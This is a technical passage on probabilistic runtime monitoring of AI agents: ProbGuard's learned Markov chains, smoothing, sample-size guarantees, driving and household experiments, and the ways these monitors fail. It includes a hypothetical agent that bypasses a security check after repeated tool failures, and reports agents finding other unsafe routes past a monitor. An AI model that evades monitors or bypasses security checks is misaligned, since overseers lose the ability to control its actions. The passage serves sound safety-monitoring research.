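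Every method in this section needs the model's next-token probabilities for any text the checker chooses. These are available for models with published weights and to developers testing their own models. The BEAVER study says that its method doesn't apply to models available only through an online interface. Some interfaces return the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which could be enough for an α-k tree with a small k if the interface also lets the user fix the beginning of the answer. The method by Nazeri and colleagues also needs the model's internal activations, which its guide uses.

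Even with full access, the probabilities may vary slightly each time a server runs the model. When the BEAVER study repeated its test of Qwen3-4B with the same settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed. The interval is exact only for the probabilities the checker received, so a prompt close to the threshold can get a different verdict when the check is repeated.

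## Checking agents through a Markov chain learned from their runs

The tree methods cover at most 32 tokens, but an agent that tidies a kitchen or handles a refund may take dozens of actions and write hundreds of tokens before each one. The results of those actions come from the environment, so the model's token probabilities don't determine the probability of a whole run. Counting what happens in recorded runs doesn't help if every state contains the full history, because almost every history occurs only once. The usual solution is to merge histories into a few abstract states that recur, such as "stove on, agent out of the kitchen", and count what follows each one.

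ProbGuard builds a Markov chain this way and uses it to monitor an agent while it works. Wang and Sun (2025) introduced the method with Christopher Poskitt and Jiali Wei in *Pro2Guard*, and a 2026 version of the paper renamed it ProbGuard. The details below come from the 2026 version unless stated otherwise.

### From observations to abstract states

One of ProbGuard's examples is a household robot that must never leave the kitchen for longer than a time T while the stove is on. The developer first chooses three predicates as the atomic propositions of the check: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time away has reached T. The program then replaces each observed state with the truth values of these predicates, which gives at most eight abstract states, however many objects and positions the simulator tracks. The hazard is the state where the stove is on, the agent is out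 of the kitchen, and the time away has reached T.

Next, the developer rules out combinations and transitions that can't occur. Suppose the timer runs only while the stove is on and the agent is away. Three of the eight combinations are then impossible, because "time is up" can be true only in the hazardous state. If T is longer than one step, the agent also can't go straight from the kitchen to the hazard. The algorithm printed in *Pro2Guard* skips any recorded transition that these rules exclude, so the evidence that a rule is wrong is lost unless the developer logs the skipped transitions.

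In a simulator, the program can read the predicates directly, but for an agent that works with text, a predicate such as "this message contains personal data" needs a labeller, and labelling errors may be correlated. If a leak requires two detectors to miss the same data, and each misses it with probability 0.05, the probability of a leak is 0.0025 if the errors are independent but may be as high as 0.05 if they aren't. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the errors are correlated.

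### Counting and smoothing

The program estimates each transition probability from the recorded runs. In a household example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from state s₀ lead to s₁, which gives 31/184 = 0.168. A transition that nobody has recorded would get a probability of 0, and the chain would treat it as impossible. To avoid this, ProbGuard adds a small number α, here 1, to the count of every transition that the developer's rules allow:

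P(s → t) = (count of s → t + α) / (count of all transitions from s + α × number of allowed transitions from s)

Suppose the other 153 transitions return to s₀, and a transition to the hazard is possible but absent from the records.

| Next state | Count | Without smoothing | With α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 153 | 0.832 | 0.824 |
| s₁ | 31 | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| hazard | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

The small change has a larger effect over a whole run because the agent can pass through s₀ many times. If every run that reaches s₁ ends safely, the probability of ever reaching the hazard rises from 0 to 1/33, or about 0.03.

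Smoothing adds an assumption about the agent. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), this kind of estimate has the lowest expected prediction loss if the true probabilities are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. With α = 1, that distribution treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely before the first observation. The assumption has little effect after 184 transitions but a large effect after ten, when a hazard that was never recorded, with two alternative outcomes, would get a probability of 1/13 (0.077).

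### Querying the chain while the agent works

At each step, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state, P=?[G ¬hazard], and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ is stricter. The monitor can stop the agent, ask the user, or prompt the model to reconsider. In an example from *Pro2Guard*, the hazard is a running microwave with a fork inside. The probability of reaching it is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With θ = 0.95, the monitor would intervene before the agent turns the microwave on.

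Running PRISM to solve the chain at every decision took 430 milliseconds on average. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, the program can instead compute the value of every state in advance. Looking the values up took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest chains and 28 milliseconds for a chain with 16 states, and each new predicate can double the number of states.

### How many runs the estimates need

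Wang and Sun calculate how many runs are needed for an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. One property, such as never reaching a given hazard, needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower figure for estimating a single probability.

A guarantee for many properties at once is harder to give, because a small error in one transition probability can cause a large error in the result. The section on computation has an extreme case, an agent that mostly waits and eventually fails with probability 0.25. If the learned chain lowered the probability of success at each step to that of failure, the computed probability of eventual failure would be 0.5, although the only wrong transition probabilities would be off by one in a million.

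The paper measures this sensitivity with a conditioning number, B. The proof shows that, with enough visits to every state, all the learned transition probabilities are probably within 0.1/B of their true values. Errors of this size can change the probability of a property by at most B times as much, or 0.1. For the household chains, B is between 1 and 481, and the guarantee requires between 530 and 100,000 runs. In the driving chains, the car stays in the same abstract state at more than 99.9 per cent of steps, and B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Wang and Sun therefore give up smoothing and the stronger guarantee for driving.

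The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 30 independent runs can be off by about 0.25 at the same confidence, so an estimate of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. Wang and Sun acknowledge the gap and argue that the monitor works in practice, so the experiments are the main evidence for it.

Even with enough runs, the calculation depends on three assumptions. The recorded runs must be independent and come from the same mix of tasks and environments as future runs. For the smoothed chain, the developer's list of possible transitions must be right. And the next abstract state must depend only on the current one.

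### Warnings in simulated driving

The first experiment used Apollo, a driving system that isn't a language model, in simulated traffic. The monitor had to predict collisions and violations of traffic laws. The 2026 version reports a warning before every violation tested. In two scenarios with laws requiring a response within a time limit, the warnings arrived up to 15.84 seconds ahead and hardly depended on θ. For collisions, a stricter threshold extended the warning time to as much as 38.66 seconds.

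The longer warning is worth much less than it seems. Wang and Sun also ran the monitor on safe drives, including lane changes, pedestrian crossings and encounters with motorcycles:

| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 100% |

A monitor that raises an alarm on every drive will always warn early. The published probabilities for a difficult left turn show how a monitor can end up doing this. In the three driving states listed, the probability of a collision is 0.416, 0.472 or 0.568, so the probability of staying safe is at most 0.584. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the probability of staying safe is below 0.7 will therefore do so in all three states. The scenario was chosen as a stress test, so these probabilities don't apply to ordinary left turns.

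The threshold of 0.3 looks useful, but the evidence is mixed. *Pro2Guard* reported no advance warning at the equivalent setting in six of seven scenarios. The 2026 version tracks the traffic rules with an automaton, which may explain the improvement.

Wang and Sun also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which uses the robustness of signal temporal logic formulas. At a robustness threshold of 0.4, REDriver gave no advance warning in the first two scenarios. REDriver's robustness margins mix speeds with distances, whereas ProbGuard's probabilities all use the same scale.

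### Safety and completed tasks in the household

In the second experiment, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled a simulated household agent at temperature 0, on tasks that could lead to hazards. The table shows the share of runs that became unsafe and the share that reached the goal. When the monitor intervenes, "stop" ends the run and "reconsider" warns the model. The last row, from *Pro2Guard*, is for AgentSpec, an earlier monitor with handwritten rules about individual actions. The figures in brackets are percentages of the value without a monitor.

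| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% (72) | 48.96% (82) |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% (53) | 41.14% (69) |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% (13) | 20.31% (34) |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% (6) | 10.42% (18) |
| Reconsider, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% (35) | 47.74% (80) |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% (49) | 59.38% (100) |

Cancelling runs at random would reduce unsafe and completed runs by the same proportion. Every ProbGuard setting reduces unsafe runs by a larger proportion than completed ones, so the chain's estimates do contain information about which runs are dangerous. But stopping the agent also prevents it from completing many tasks. The strictest setting prevents 94 per cent of the unsafe runs and more than four fifths of the completed ones. AgentSpec has fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones than ProbGuard with θ at 0.3 or 0.5.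 The "reconsider" setting has fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec but also completes fewer tasks, so the choice between them depends on how bad the hazards are.

The table can't show how many tasks the agent completed safely, because a run can reach the goal and enter an unsafe state on the way. That number can be very different from the figures in either column. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

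Neither experiment covers an agent that handles email, bank accounts or files. *Pro2Guard* left such agents out because the benchmarks for them contain less randomness, which should make violations easier to predict. Even if this is true of the benchmarks, the omission leaves the method untested on the agents that most companies deploy.

### When the environment is already known

Learning the transitions is unnecessary when a complete model of the environment already exists. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a Markov decision process written in PRISM's language and uses a language model only to choose the actions. The paper's tool prompts the language model for an action in the current state, then adds the states that could follow. It repeats this for every state the policy can reach and passes the resulting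 chain to Storm.

The policy is memoryless, meaning that the prompt contains only the current state. With a fixed random seed, the same prompt always produces the same action. The Markov assumption therefore holds by construction, and the probabilities have no sampling error. They describe only the environment's randomness, and another seed could give a different policy.

The experiments covered three small tasks and five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the taxi task, the model has to reach a fuel station. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes, and two thirds of its moves slip sideways. In the third task, it trades a stock. The table gives the probability of the unsafe outcome in each task and includes, for comparison, a policy trained on that task by reinforcement learning.

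| Policy | Runs out of fuel | Falls into the water | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake is probably a failure. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, exactly what it would have if the model always answered "up". The agent would then slide back and forth along the top row forever, never coming near a hole or the goal. Similarly, a trader that never buys anything can't go bankrupt. A second query for the probability of reaching the goal would reveal both cases, with little extra computation because the chain already exists.

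Building the chain is slow because the model has to answer a prompt for every state. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Two of its answers in the taxi task were invalid, so its score there may partly reflect how the tool handles invalid answers. The models tested are much weaker than current ones, and Gross and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the method. The obstacle for most real agents is that nobody has a complete model of their environment, such as a user's inbox and the people who write to it.

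### History that the predicates drop

A learned chain can be wrong even when its counts are accurate. Suppose an agent calls a tool that sometimes fails. After one failure it retries, and the retry succeeds half the time. After two failures in a row, it always bypasses a security check. The developer has chosen only one predicate, "the last call failed".

If 100 runs contain a first failure, 50 of them succeed on the second attempt and end. The other 50 fail again and then bypass the check. From the state "failed", the records therefore contain 50 transitions to success, 50 back to "failed" and 50 to the bypass, so without smoothing each has a probability of 1/3. With x for the probability of an eventual bypass:

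x = 1/3 × x + 1/3

The solution is x = 0.5. This is correct after the first failure, but the true value after the second is 1. A monitor with θ = 0.3 would not intervene then, because it would still put the probability of staying safe at 0.5 when a bypass was certain. More runs wouldn't help, since the counts already match the agent's behaviour exactly. Wang and Sun list this problem as the first threat to the validity of their results, and their sample-size guarantee doesn't cover it.

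The developer can test for this problem by splitting the counts according to the previous state. Here, none of the 100 first failures leads directly to a bypass, while all 50 second failures do. If the abstraction were adequate, the two groups would differ only by chance. The developer can fix the abstraction by adding the missing predicate, "two failures in a row". In ProbGuard's stove example, "the time away has reached T" similarly puts part of the history into the current state.

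If nobody knows which part of the history matters, the chain can use the last k abstract states as its state. *From Markov to Laplace* describes smoothing for this case, in which the program counts only the transitions that follow the same k states. This approach needs a lot of data, because 16 abstract states with k = 3 give up to 4,096 combinations, and most of them may never occur in the recorded runs.

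Another option is a hidden Markov model, in which the monitor infers the true state from what it observes. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn such models with an interval for each transition probability. Their monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those intervals. If the real system's transition probabilities lie within the intervals, this risk is never lower than the risk an ideal monitor would report from the same observations. Their program also tests the learned model and refines it where the monitor's verdicts are poor. But the developer has to know the hidden states and the possible transitions in advance. Physics can supply some of this knowledge for vehicles, but there is no comparable source for the reasons why a language model changes its behaviour.

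### Dangerous transitions that nobody recorded

Smoothing gives an unrecorded transition a probability above 0, but that estimate may still be too low. In the earlier example, smoothing gave the hazard a probability of 0.005 per step. After 184 transitions without the event, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/184, or 0.016. Using that limit in the chain raises the probability of ever reaching the hazard from about 0.03 to about 0.09. A monitor with θ = 0.95 would intervene at the higher value but not at the lower one. The driving chains have no smoothing, so they give an unrecorded transition a probability of 0.

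A simple test is to list the allowed transitions with few or no observations, set the probability of each to its upper limit in turn, and solve the chain again. If the verdict changes, the developer needs more runs from the state where that transition starts, and can get them by starting the agent there instead of waiting for it to arrive by chance. *Pro2Guard* also suggests adversarial scenarios. These can reveal that a transition exists, but may overstate how often it occurs in ordinary use, so the developer should keep those counts separate.

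### When the agent or its tasks change

The chain describes one agent, with one model and one prompt, on one mix of tasks. A new version of the model may behave differently in the same abstract state, and the old counts would not show the change. Suppose that after an update, 55 of 184 transitions from s₀ lead to s₁, compared with 31 of 184 before. The difference of 0.13 is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. A developer who pooled the old and new runs would estimate the transition probability as 0.234, which is wrong for both versions. It is better to discard the old counts and record new runs. Wang and Sun list updating the chain during use as future work.

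The monitor can itself cause such a change. A chain learned from unmonitored runs doesn't describe how the agent behaves after the monitor prompts it to reconsider. The agent may become more careful, or it may look for another way to do the same thing, as the customer-service agents did.

Checking the monitor's calibration on fresh runs can reveal any of these failures. When the monitor estimates a 0.7 probability of staying safe, about 70 per cent of the runs should stay safe. During this test, the monitor should only record its estimates, because an intervention would change the outcome it predicted. If the equipment is dangerous, the test therefore has to run in a simulator.
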